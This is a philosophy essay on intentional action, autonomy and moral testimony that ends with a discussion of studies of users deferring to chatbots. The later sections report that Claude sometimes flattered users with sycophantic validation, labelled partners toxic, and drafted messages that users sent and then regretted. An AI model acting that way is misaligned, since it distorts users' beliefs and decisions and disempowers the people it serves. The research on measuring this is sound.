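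### Doing what makes sense

David Velleman gives self-knowledge a larger part in action, holding that agents aim to do what makes sense to them. *Autonomy as Practical Understanding* (Hadisi, 2024) describes him as claiming that intentional action by its nature aims at self-knowledge, and autonomous action at self-understanding. A familiar experience gives the idea some support. A woman who finds herself in the kitchen with no idea why she went there usually stops until she remembers. On Velleman's view, she stops because she wants to know what she is doing, and for the moment she can make more sense of standing still than of doing anything else.

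People do plenty of things that make little sense to them. Hadisi gives the example of someone who values a colleague as a friend but is jealous of her success, asks an unfair question at her talk, and then feels ashamed and weak. Velleman can say that the questioner aimed to make sense to herself and failed, just as someone who reasons badly still aims at the truth. It is harder to believe that she should have had that aim. A man who thinks of himself as a coward would easily understand why he ran away, and might be baffled if he stayed to help. But it seems to me that his surprise at staying would not make him a worse agent.

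Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that the concept of an intelligible action is more basic than the concept of an action. The usual approach starts with action and treats intelligibility as something that particular actions have or lack. MacIntyre thought that we understand what an action is by starting from those we can make sense of in terms of a person's intentions, motives and purposes, and that an unintelligible action is a failed candidate for an intelligible one. He imagined standing at a bus stop when a stranger suddenly tells him the Latin name of the common wild duck. He understands the sentence but doesn't know what the man is doing by saying it. The remark would make sense if the man had mistaken him for somebody who asked about ducks yesterday, or if the man were a spy giving a password.

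The man with the password, like the tomato-throwers in Buñol, knows exactly what he is doing, and only the bystander is puzzled. MacIntyre uses accountability to connect being an agent with making sense to others, since others can ask an agent for an account of what she has done, and she can give one. Anscombe's question "Why?" is a request for such an account. But a person can have an account and never be asked for it, or give it to people who don't understand it. So MacIntyre's claim is more plausible as a claim about how we come to recognise actions than as a requirement that each action make sense to somebody else.

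### Hadisi's argument

Hadisi builds a theory of autonomy, by which he means complete self-government, on Anscombe's idea. He wants the theory to satisfy two conditions. First, it must allow that some actions are a person's own, and that we may blame her for them, although they are not autonomous. He gives the example of Tony, who has decided after careful thought to leave a terrorist organisation, but gives in to his anger when an order arrives and takes part in an attack. Taking part is Tony's own doing and shows something about his character, even though he acts against his judgement. Second, the theory must count most ordinary human activity as autonomous to some degree. Hadisi agrees with Kant that we owe it to one another to assume that our choices are autonomous unless there is overwhelming evidence against it, and that assumption would be unreasonable if autonomy were rare.

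Hadisi distinguishes three levels of achievement. A person who merely has a true belief about what she is doing acts voluntarily, one who knows what she is doing acts intentionally, and one who understands it acts autonomously. Each of these comes in degrees. The belief, knowledge or understanding must also be practical, which for him means that it helps determine what sort of action she is performing. A man who types a paper knowing that the noise annoys his wife may be typing partly to annoy her, or he may merely foresee that he will. The noise is the same either way, so whether he annoys her intentionally depends on what he represents as his end.

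Hadisi illustrates understanding with a cup of tea. Someone who makes tea intentionally knows that she is boiling water, taking out a teabag and having a break from writing, and she knows how these things fit together. Someone who also understands what she is doing grasps how it connects to her values, and how it should change if something else changed. Suppose she values her mental health and sees that she would be better off having tea more often and watching the news less. If she runs out of tea, she gets up from the couch and goes to the shop. Her understanding is practical because it shows in what she is disposed to do.

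Hadisi does not set the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. An action is intentional to the degree that the agent controls it.
2. When nobody is coercing her, her control consists in her practical knowledge of what she is doing and her knowledge of how to do it.
3. So her action is intentional to the degree that she has this knowledge. (From 1 and 2.)
4. An intentional action is autonomous to the degree that the agent governs it in the light of her values as a whole, and adjusts it when circumstances or values change.
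5. Governing an action in this way consists in acting from a true grasp of how it depends on her other actions, her intentions and her values, which is what Hadisi calls practical understanding.
6. So, unless something such as coercion interferes, her action is autonomous to the degree that she acts from practical understanding. (From 4 and 5.)

The first premise is appealing. Someone who jumps up and down when she hears she has won the lottery has less control over what she does than someone who deliberates and then resigns from her job, and Hadisi thinks the resignation is more intentional. He also cites as evidence that English speakers say "very intentional" and "less intentional", but I doubt this shows much. A journalist who calls an assault "completely intentional" probably means it was certainly no accident. Hadisi concedes a related problem with the psychological studies he cites,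 which do not always separate degrees of intention from degrees of confidence that there was an intention.

Hadisi assumes the second premise without defending it. The premise belongs to strong cognitivism, the view that an intention is a kind of cognitive state, something that can be true or false, and that wanting is no part of it. He says his aim is to find out what a theory of autonomy looks like if strong cognitivism is correct. He also acknowledges that even Velleman, who is sympathetic to cognitivism, finds some versions of it "causally perverse". If knowledge is supposed to bring about the action it is knowledge of, it is hard to see how the agent can have that knowledge before there is an action to know about. Speaks's doubt about the order of explanation also applies here.

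On Hadisi's theory, the first man at the pump doesn't understand how his action bears on what he values, however carefully he has thought about it. He works the handle knowingly, and he presumably wants the household to have clean water, but he is badly wrong about what the pumping will do. Many theories of autonomy require only that a person's desires, plans and values fit together, as this man's do. Hadisi requires them to fit the facts too. That is more than meaningful agency requires, since the man can already assess and revise his reasons and lacks only the information that would make him do so.

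A standard objection to theories like this one is that they start a regress. If a person must do something to govern herself, it seems that she must also govern that act. Hadisi answers with the case of Mary, whom a group of scientists and philosophers have "brainwashed" by supplying her with only accurate information. She did not choose her sources, but she has learned from them, and Hadisi sees no reason to deny that she acts autonomously. In his view, knowledge and understanding are part of what agency is, and we don't need a prior exercise of agency to acquire them. His contrasting case is Tommy, who grew up on racist propaganda and gives money to a racist organisation because he believes that the group it attacks has damaged the economy. Tommy is probably not acting fully autonomously, because he is probably wrong about what his donation will do. Hadisi doesn't excuse him, since Tommy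 knows that he is paying people who promote violence.

The reply to the regress works if Mary can still tell good information from bad, as Hadisi supposes. If years with her teachers had taken that ability away, she would believe the same truths and act in the same way, but she would not notice if they began to lie to her. Hadisi could say that she would then no longer adjust to reasons as understanding requires, but he would be relying on what she would do in other circumstances, not just on how much she now knows.

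### The carbon copier

Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten carbon copies. The man does not know whether he is succeeding and is not confident that he is. Davidson says that if he is succeeding, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally. Anscombe seems committed to denying this, because the man does not know that he is making ten copies.

Hadisi cites Michael Thompson and Will Small, who accept the denial. They hold that the man does not make ten copies intentionally, because he does not control whether the tenth copy comes out. This view is consistent but rather severe. The man wants ten copies, has chosen a sensible way of getting them, and gets them because he chose it. People often act without knowing that they will succeed, and it would be odd to deny that a goalkeeper saved a penalty intentionally because he did not know he would save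 it.

Speaks considers a weaker principle, taken from Kieran Setiya, that whenever someone does something intentionally, he is doing something that he believes he is doing. The copier believes that he is pressing hard, so he is not a counterexample. But the weaker principle doesn't determine which of an agent's actions are intentional. A man who turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to, and he believes he is turning on the light. Speaks suggests adding that an "in order to" must connect the action the agent knows about to the one in question. The copier presses hard in order to make copies, but the man doesn't turn on the light in order to alert the burglar.

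Hadisi himself replies that the copier makes ten copies intentionally to a large degree. The copier lacks one important belief about what he is doing, but he knows that he is trying to make ten copies, that he is pressing with a pen, and what might go wrong. Hadisi contrasts him with a man who has taken a pill and thinks he is at home making tea, but is actually throwing bananas at strangers in the park. That man knows almost nothing about what he is doing and controls almost none of it. The copier would make the copies more intentionally if he knew they were coming out, and less intentionally if he didn't even know he had picked up a pen.

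A critic might object that picking up a pen and making ten copies are different actions, so knowledge of the first cannot make the second intentional. Hadisi replies that the actions are systematically related, because picking up the pen and trying to make copies are ordinarily parts of making copies. He adds that some pieces of knowledge are more relevant than others, and that the number of things a person knows is not what matters. The reply is reasonable but makes the theory less definite, because we now need a way to tell how relevant each piece of knowledge is.

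I also doubt that knowing of his success always makes the copier's action more intentional. Suppose he can lift a corner of the stack while he writes. If the tenth sheet looks faint, he can press harder, so looking gives him more control. Now suppose instead that an assistant looks at the tenth sheet just as he finishes the last word and tells him that it is legible. He learns something important about what he is doing, but too late to affect how he does it. The first case supports the link between knowledge and control, but the second suggests that the link holds only for knowledge the agent can still use. Neither case involves the knowledge without observation that interested Anscombe, because the copier either looks or is told by someone who has looked.

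Hadisi tests the theory with a case from Alfred Mele and Paul Moser. Fred is alone in the control room of a nuclear reactor that is about to explode. He can stop it only by typing a ten-digit code, which he does not know. He types the first ten digits that come to mind, and they are correct. It is natural to say that Fred intentionally saved many lives, although he had no idea that he would. Hadisi answers that Fred knew what he was trying to achieve, which computer to use and how many digits to type, and that he would have acted more intentionally if he had known the code.

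In the second case, a philosopher intends to knock over her glass to distract her commentator, and the intention upsets her so much that her hand shakes and knocks it over. Frederick Adams and Mele, who devised the case, think she plainly did not knock it over intentionally, even though she seems to have all the right thoughts. Hadisi, however, thinks she knocks it over more intentionally than someone whose hand shakes because of last night's election results, since she may already have filled the glass and turned towards it with her plan in mind. But she has less than full practical knowledge, because she doesn't represent the shaking as her means of knocking the glass over.

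Here Anscombe's way of talking seems better to me than Hadisi's. The philosopher intentionally filled the glass and turned towards it, but then her hand shook and the glass fell, which was not intentional at all. Once we have said under which descriptions she acted intentionally, we don't need to assign the fall an intermediate degree of intentionality. Degrees are more helpful with Fred and the copier, who are doing the thing in question on purpose but have only partial control over it.

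### Habit and skill

A pianist playing a fast passage can't say what her fourth finger is doing, and would probably play worse if she tried to keep track of it. Experts control what they do extremely well, apparently because they no longer have to guide each movement with effort. This seems to count against the claim that control consists in knowledge. Hadisi follows Small in appealing to "intelligent habits", which reflect a person's knowledge of what she is doing even when she isn't thinking about it. On this view, a beginner controls her playing through conscious knowledge, and an expert through implicit knowledge and knowing how.

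"Implicit knowledge" risks becoming a name for whatever makes the expert's playing controlled, in which case the theory could never fail. Anscombe's question gives a partial check. If we interrupt the pianist and ask why she is playing that passage, she can answer at once that she is practising for Thursday, even if she wasn't thinking about Thursday as she played. If we ask why her fourth finger came down before her third, she may have no idea. So she can easily state what she knows about her action under broad descriptions, but finds this hard or impossible under narrow ones. Similarly, an experienced driver may no longer be able to describe how she changes gear, but she knows that she is changing gear because of the hill.

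She seems to need comprehension at the level at which she has reasons, while below that level she can rely on enabledness. But skill does not guarantee that a person knows what she is doing under the description that matters to her. A man who means to drive to the dentist may turn left at the lights out of habit, as he does on all other mornings, and head for his office. He drives as skilfully as ever, but when his passenger asks why he is going to the office, he says he didn't realise he was. He turned the wheel intentionally, but by Anscombe's test he was not going to the office intentionally.

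### What the concept is for

Philosophers may disagree about the copier because the concept of intentional action serves more than one purpose. Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, argues that the concept helps people decide which of the many things happening around them to evaluate. Within a few seconds, somebody sitting outside a café might see a couple walking, a door slamming, a dog barking and a person tripping. We could assess any of these as good, bad, rude or careless, but we don't have the time or attention to assess them all. To pick out directly those that most deserve evaluation, we would need to know a good deal about their causes, their consequences and the local customs, which we usually don't. It is far easier to notice what people are doing intentionally. Intentional actions are also worth evaluating, because praise and blame are likely to change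 them and because they tell us something about the person. We can therefore use the concept as a proxy for what Kelley calls evaluative priority.

A stand-in has to be fairly accurate and easy to use, and Kelley thinks that people trade off these two demands differently. Agents typically know what they are doing, so a knowledge requirement is easy to use, but it excludes the copier. One reason to include him is that his copying may deserve evaluation as much as anyone else's, since it expresses his aims and he would respond to criticism of it. Kelley concludes that knowledge is necessary for complete control of the kind that intentional action involves, though someone can act intentionally with less control.

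Kelley and Hadisi are therefore closer on the copier's knowledge than they first appear. Both connect knowledge with the amount of control, and both allow that the copier can act intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding. But when control is partial, Hadisi says that the copying is partly intentional, whereas Kelley holds that an action either is intentional or isn't. Since control comes in degrees, Kelley's view needs a threshold, and Kelley proposes that the need to direct evaluation helps to set it. On that view, premise 1 of Hadisi's argument is false as it stands. A revised version might survive, in which practical knowledge accounts for how much control a person has, and our purposes in evaluating people determine how much control an intentional action requires.

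Kelley's proposal also applies to the second man at the pump, who knows about the poison and is only doing his job. Experiments have repeatedly found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is morally bad than when it is good, even if the agent seems to have had the same control over both. Kelley notes that some studies have found the reverse in certain cultures. Many people would probably say that this man poisons the household intentionally, whatever Anscombe's test implies. Kelley proposes that people let an action's moral importance influence their verdict when that importance is obvious and the agent has a middling degree of control, but not when the agent has no control. This is why forgetting a partner's birthday remains unintentional however bad it is.

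This explanation is attractive but a little too flexible. If people call an action intentional, they may be favouring accuracy, and if they refuse, they may be favouring ease of use. To test the explanation, we would need to know in advance which demand people will favour. Kelley describes the explanations as sketches and says the empirical case is far from complete.

### Drawing with an image generator

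Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, apply Anscombe's account to people who use generative AI. They describe a man sketching a robot. He knows that he is moving his pencil to draw a robot, and that he is drawing it to express his enthusiasm for the way people and AI interact. He then asks an AI tool to produce the robot's arm. When someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say that the AI rendered it like that. Zhang and Varshney conclude that using the tool has reduced his practical knowledge and, with it, his agency.

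They add that a technical explanation might not help him. Following Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, they distinguish a system that is too complex to follow from one whose workings are visible but don't correspond to any reason a person would recognise. Even if somebody proved to the sketcher that the shading was mathematically optimal, he could not connect it with anything he was trying to express.

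The pump example suggests a more limited conclusion. The man pumps intentionally even though he knows nothing about the rhythm he is beating out. Similarly, the sketcher may have no reason for the direction of the shading and still know that he is adding an arm, that he is using a tool to do it, and what the picture is for. If he looks at the result and keeps it because he likes it, he keeps it intentionally and can give his reason. He has lost a set of narrower descriptions under which he might have acted intentionally. This is a serious loss for an artist who cares about shading, but it may not be a loss at all for someone who needs a quick drawing of a robot for a birthday card.

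Zhang and Varshney's second argument draws on Ben Laurence's work on collective action. They say that a sailor who hauls on a rope without knowing the crew's plan still acts intentionally, because he can defer to the captain, who knows it. The sketcher has nobody to defer to, since in their view an AI tool is not conscious and cannot give or take reasons as a fellow subject. If they are right about the tool, the two cases do differ in this respect. But the sailor defers to the captain about the purpose of his action, whereas the sketcher knows his purpose and lacks a reason for only one detail. The argument would apply better to someone who let an AI system decide what to draw and why. Zhang and Varshney also do not settle whether intentional action always needs other people, although much of their case depends on it.

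Their practical proposals, which they present as preliminary and in need of testing, include interfaces that explain more or give users a moment to reflect. The most concrete proposal, quoted from a group of theologians and ethicists, is that people should learn every step of a process before automating it, so that they know what they are handing over and where the AI could go wrong. A sketcher who had shaded a few arms by hand might still not know why the tool shaded this one as it did, but he could say what he would have done differently and redo the shading himself.

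## Moral advice taken on trust

A man who lets an image generator shade a robot's arm gives up a reason for one detail of his drawing. People who let others supply their moral conclusions may give up more. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor knows the friend is normally reliable, so she believes her. Many philosophers find this troubling, though nobody would mind if Eleanor took her friend's word about train times.

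Hills objects that even if the friend is right, Eleanor still doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. For Hills, moral understanding consists of the same abilities as understanding why a program prints "1 bottles". Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow and give explanations of why it is wrong, reason from the facts to that verdict and back again, and do the same for similar cases.

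Eleanor could probably follow an explanation if her friend offered one. But her friend's verdict doesn't give her the other abilities, and she will need them when a neighbour hits a deer with his car and offers her some of the venison. She can accept it if eating meat is wrong because of how farms treat animals, but not if it is wrong because animals are not ours to eat. Eleanor knows only that eating meat is wrong, so she will probably turn down the venison and go on buying eggs from caged hens, and though she might be right about both, it would only be by luck.

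Her friend could also have given her a reason. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, point out that accepting on someone's word that an action is wrong because it is unjust seems less objectionable than accepting only that it is wrong. If the friend says that the problem is the suffering on farms, Eleanor can work out what to do about the venison and the eggs. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes cooperative testimony from testimony to which the hearer mostly defers, and argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding. So Hills's complaint is strongest against verdicts given without reasons. But even a reason may not be enough, because Eleanor could learn it as Ryle's chess player learned his maxims.

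### Acting for the right reasons

Hills also holds that moral understanding is vital to virtue and to morally worthy action, as Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, explains. A morally worthy action is one for which the person deserves moral credit. Kant's example of an action without moral worth is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. Applied to Eleanor, the argument goes roughly like this:

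1. An action has moral worth only if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. If eating meat is wrong, the reason is something about animals, people or the climate, and not that Eleanor's friend thinks so.
3. When Eleanor refuses a steak, she does it because her friend told her that eating meat is wrong.
4. So her refusal is right but has no moral worth. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
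5. To act regularly for the reasons that make actions right, a person has to grasp those reasons, which takes moral understanding.
6. So an adult who wants to act well should try to gain moral understanding and use it, instead of taking verdicts on trust. (From 1 and 5.)

Premise 3 is open to doubt. Eleanor wants to avoid doing wrong, not to please her friend, and she treats her friend's word as evidence of what is wrong, as a driver treats a road sign as evidence of the speed limit. Her reason for refusing the steak may be that eating it is wrong. It would be harsh to give her no credit for giving up a food she likes, though someone who spares animals only because cruelty is wrong, and feels nothing about their pain, does seem to be missing something.

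The last step is also open to question. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony yields at best knowledge, and that understanding matters to virtue in ways that knowledge does not, but argues that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal, not bad. If Eleanor ignores her friend, she eats the steak and gains no understanding. The argument gives her a reason to ask her friend why eating it is wrong, but no reason to ignore the advice. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys several other things that might be wrong with trusting a moral verdict, including damage to a person's character. It also covers "debunking" explanations, on which trusting the verdict is perfectly rational.

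### In defence of asking

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that Eleanor is an unusual case. People take moral advice all the time, and doing so usually seems sensible. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it is fair to ask his parents, who are richer, to pay more than hers. They know his parents would be happy to pay, so they need a friend's advice only about whether it is fair. Because the money would help them, they don't trust themselves to judge. In another of Sliwa's examples, Anna tries to be polite but can't always tell when her emails are rude, so she relies on a friend who can. Sliwa compares her to a doctor learning to read X-rays, who gets better by asking a more experienced colleague about the difficult ones.

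Hills distinguishes taking advice, which means scrutinising it and using it to guide one's own reflection, from taking testimony, which means simply believing it. Sliwa thinks this distinction fails to separate the good cases from the bad ones. If Tom and Sara distrust their own judgement, thinking the matter over again gives them another chance to talk themselves into asking for the money. People also need to reflect on non-moral testimony. For example, a patient should not simply believe a doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache.

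Sliwa explains the troubling cases differently. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child is shockingly ignorant, but given his ignorance, he is right to phone. Eleanor's mistake is to ask only one friend about a controversial question, when another friend, just as reliable in general, might have told her that eating meat is fine. Similarly, the owner of a painting can't settle whether it is a Monet by asking one expert when the experts disagree. Other people ask for bad reasons or stop making their own decisions. Maria has so little confidence that she lets her husband make all her moral decisions, and Sliwa says she "seems to have given up as an agent". Sliwa thinks it would be just as bad if Maria deferred to her husband about her clothes and meals.

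The controversy is a good reason for Eleanor to be less confident, but it doesn't explain her problem with the venison. If all her friends agreed that eating meat was wrong, she would have much better evidence but still wouldn't know what to say to her neighbour. Sliwa's later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much. On Sliwa's view, Anna can come to understand rudeness by learning to hear it, even if she can't say what gives it away. Hills's abilities are closer to comprehension, since most of them involve explaining, while Sliwa's is closer to enabledness, and Eleanor has little of either when it comes to meat.

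David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. In one example, a man knows that he tends to support wars at first and later conclude that they were unjust, while a friend usually gets it right from the start. Another war is about to begin. If the man relies on his own judgement, he is more likely to support something terrible, and the people in the war bear that risk. Putting them in more danger so that he can reach his own conclusion would be self-indulgent. Enoch still grants that there is something unfortunate about having to defer. Sreenivasen (2023) goes further and denies that any "stain" attaches to taking advice from someone who knows the right thing to do when you don't.

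Enoch's argument is persuasive when the stakes for other people are high and the adviser has a known record. It doesn't show that the man who defers has everything he could want. He supports the right side, but he can't explain to his children why the war was wrong, and if his friend dies, he will be no better at judging wars than he was before.

### Huckleberry Finn

Eleanor has a true moral belief without the reasons for it. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, has the opposite problem. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. But when two armed men ask him who is on the raft, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his weakness.

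Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), thinks that Huck acts for the right reason when he helps Jim, even though he believes he is acting wrongly. On her reading, Huck's time with Jim has changed how he sees Jim. Jim's hopes and fears have come to matter to him as any friend's would, so Huck is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, although he would never put it that way. That same fact makes it right to help Jim. Arpaly therefore gives Huck more credit than a common interpretation does, on which his sympathy overcame his bad principles.

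Arpaly and Hills agree that moral worth depends on acting for the reasons that make an action right. They differ over whether the person must recognise that those reasons make it right. If Arpaly is right, a single action can have moral worth without moral understanding, since Huck couldn't explain why he was right and would draw the wrong conclusion if he tried. He still knows what he is doing, and if asked why he told the men that story, he could say that he wanted to keep them away from Jim. His action is intentional, and his mistake is in judging it to be morally wrong.

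Hills can reasonably reply that Huck's good response depends on knowing Jim, and that he might well have reported a runaway he had never met. Someone who understood why slavery was wrong would have helped the stranger too. This supports the claim that understanding helps people act well regularly, but not the claim that every worthy action requires it. Huck's case also shows that moral credit doesn't require meaningful agency. He deserves praise for acting on his reasons, even though he can't properly assess them because he mistakes the best of them for a failing.

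### Judging what no rule settles

Suppose Eleanor visits her ninety-year-old grandmother, who has spent all day cooking a leg of lamb and doesn't know that Eleanor has changed her mind about eating meat. Eleanor can't work out from "Eating meat is wrong" alone whether to eat the lamb, refuse it, or eat only the potatoes and say she had a late lunch. A longer rule might cover this case but would miss some other one. Aristotle called the capacity to judge well in such situations practical wisdom.

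Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, so some cases will be ones the lawmaker didn't foresee. He compared good judgement in these cases to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bends to fit the shape of the stone. Practical wisdom includes general knowledge, but he thought that knowledge of particulars was often more useful. For example, someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, won't make anybody healthier, while someone who knows only that chicken is good for you will do better. He also thought that young people could excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, which takes experience.

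Altepeter explains in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* that Hills draws on Aristotle, who says that the virtuous person sees what is true in each set of circumstances. Hills concludes that such a person is "her own moral compass", whereas someone who relies on testimony only has access to one. But Aristotle also advised people to pay as much attention to the unproved opinions of experienced elders as to proofs, because experience has given the elders an eye for what is right. His advice fits Sliwa's example of the trainee with the X-rays well. While Eleanor is learning, she may have good reason to accept unexplained advice, as long as she becomes better at judging for herself.

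Aristotle's objection applies easily to machines that follow moral rules. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that uses a utilitarian calculation to choose the least harmful crash, and calls such systems morally passive. The objection is harder to apply to chatbots, because a user can describe her grandmother, the lamb and the family history and get advice about that particular dinner.

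### What people ask Claude to decide

People do ask chatbots such questions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025 to find out how often the conversations could disempower users. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

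Sharma and colleagues give the example of a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might leave her beliefs alone but influence her to put economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. Or she might be short of time and let it write a public comment that doesn't express her view. In each case, she could still submit a comment intentionally. They therefore distinguish disempowerment from a loss of agency, since a person can be very effective in pursuing aims that aren't really hers. Disempowerment in their sense is closer to a loss of meaningful agency.

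A conversation seldom reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where users had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. For value judgements, the rating is mild if users occasionally ask for an opinion but still make the judgement themselves, moderate if they regularly ask for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person, and severe if they systematically hand over their moral judgement. For beliefs, the severe category covers replies that confirm delusions or contain fabricated information. For actions, it covers users who outsource many decisions in different parts of their lives.

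Anthropic's *disempowerment patterns*, the company's summary of the research, gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%), and in roughly 5% of those about society and culture or about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the conversations. Severe cases are rare, but if the same rate applied to a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

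In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few pushed back. Claude most often judged somebody's character, for example by calling a partner toxic or narcissistic. In the conversations with similar potential for distorted actions, Claude most often wrote complete scripts, such as messages to a partner, which users appeared to send unchanged.

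The ratings for value judgements fit Hills's view better than Sliwa's. If Anna regularly asked Claude whether she was treating her colleagues decently, she might well count as a moderate case, even if every answer was correct and she was learning from them. Sharma and colleagues don't think deference is harmful in itself. They compare these conversations to visiting a doctor, who could disempower a patient simply because he controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her health. So the table shows how often there was potential for harm, not how often harm occurred.

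The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found signs involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs involving actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They knew that they were sending a message, and presumably why, but didn't recognise the wording as something they would say. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) proposes that psychologists measure people's sense of having made a decision separately from their sense of controlling their movements and the results. These users would be good subjects for such measurements because they clearly controlled whether the messages were sent.

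The search found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because people who have adopted someone else's verdict seldom complain about it. Eleanor, for example, has no complaint about her friend. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, and they think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low.

Mistakes in the ratings could also make the figures too high. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 4,000 as severe for value judgements, those errors would account for about half of the severe cases. When rating whether users treated Claude as an authority, the model wrongly flagged several who had made Claude call *them* "Master".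 Sharma and colleagues say that their results are not precise estimates.

### How users rated the exchanges

Sharma and colleagues applied the same disempowerment ratings to more than 500,000 Claude.ai interactions that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. People may enjoy exchanges that are bad for them, or many of these exchanges may have been helpful, since someone who gets good moral advice will probably approve of it too.

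In interactions with signs of actual disempowerment, the share of thumbs up was below average for value judgements and actions. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. For beliefs the share stayed above average, presumably because people who have accepted a false belief don't know it. People who leave feedback may also differ from other users. In the same feedback data, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to changes in the models, the users or who chose to leave feedback.

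Companies can use such feedback to train assistants, which is a problem if the feedback rewards replies that disempower people. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not make disempowering ones much more or much less common.

Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and Claude models did most of the rating. Anthropic has an interest in low numbers. It also has access to conversations that outsiders can't see, and some of the findings are unflattering to its product. The researchers have published their prompts so that others can apply the same scheme to other assistants, and ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists *Who's in Charge?* among its papers. An independent team applying the scheme to another company's conversations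 would be a better check than the published prompts or the ICML listing.

### Whether it matters who gives the advice

People seem to follow moral advice from a chatbot about as readily as advice from a person. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 189 British participants read six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Each participant read advice, written by the language model GPT-4o, that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. Half believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and half believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Judgements were roughly 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale after selfish advice than after generous advice. The supposed source made no significant difference, although participants rated the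 philosopher as more reliable.

In a second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot questions and received either useful advice or nonsense. The nonsensical chatbot told one person who asked about lazy teammates that daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant might help. Participants rated it far lower than the useful one. But when it then gave the prepared advice about a dilemma, its users changed their minds about as much as the useful chatbot's users did.

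The third experiment tested whether people respond to the reasons given for advice. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons (for example, that laptops are sentient and resent a low price). Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. Judgements became about 7 points more selfish after the recommendation without reasons and about 7 points less selfish after the one with absurd reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They report that Krügel and colleagues independently found that adding a justification made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing someone's life.

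This is good evidence that fluent reasons add little to a recommendation, but it doesn't prove that participants ignored reasons. To keep the lengths similar, the advice without reasons restated the dilemma, including the fact that the laptop might sell for $300. The extra $100 is the main reason for the selfish option, and participants knew about it in every condition. Some may have weighed it again after the recommendation, which would be a little of what Hills wants.

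Hills's argument applies equally to advice from a person and from a chatbot, because it concerns what the recipient can do afterwards. If Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because Claude told her so, the venison will puzzle her just as much. Landes and colleagues think that deferring to a language model is worse than deferring to a person, since its output comes from statistical patterns in language and not from any concern for the truth. But what matters is whether the advice is reliable, which is why people are right to rely on a pocket calculator even though it has no concern for the truth either.

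The arguments for deference are weaker when the adviser is a chatbot. Tom and Sara should ask a friend because the friend doesn't share their interest in the money. If they ask a chatbot in a way that shows which answer they want, it may give them that answer. Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, meaning replies that flatter users by agreeing with them. Friends flatter too, but Tom and Sara can choose one who doesn't.

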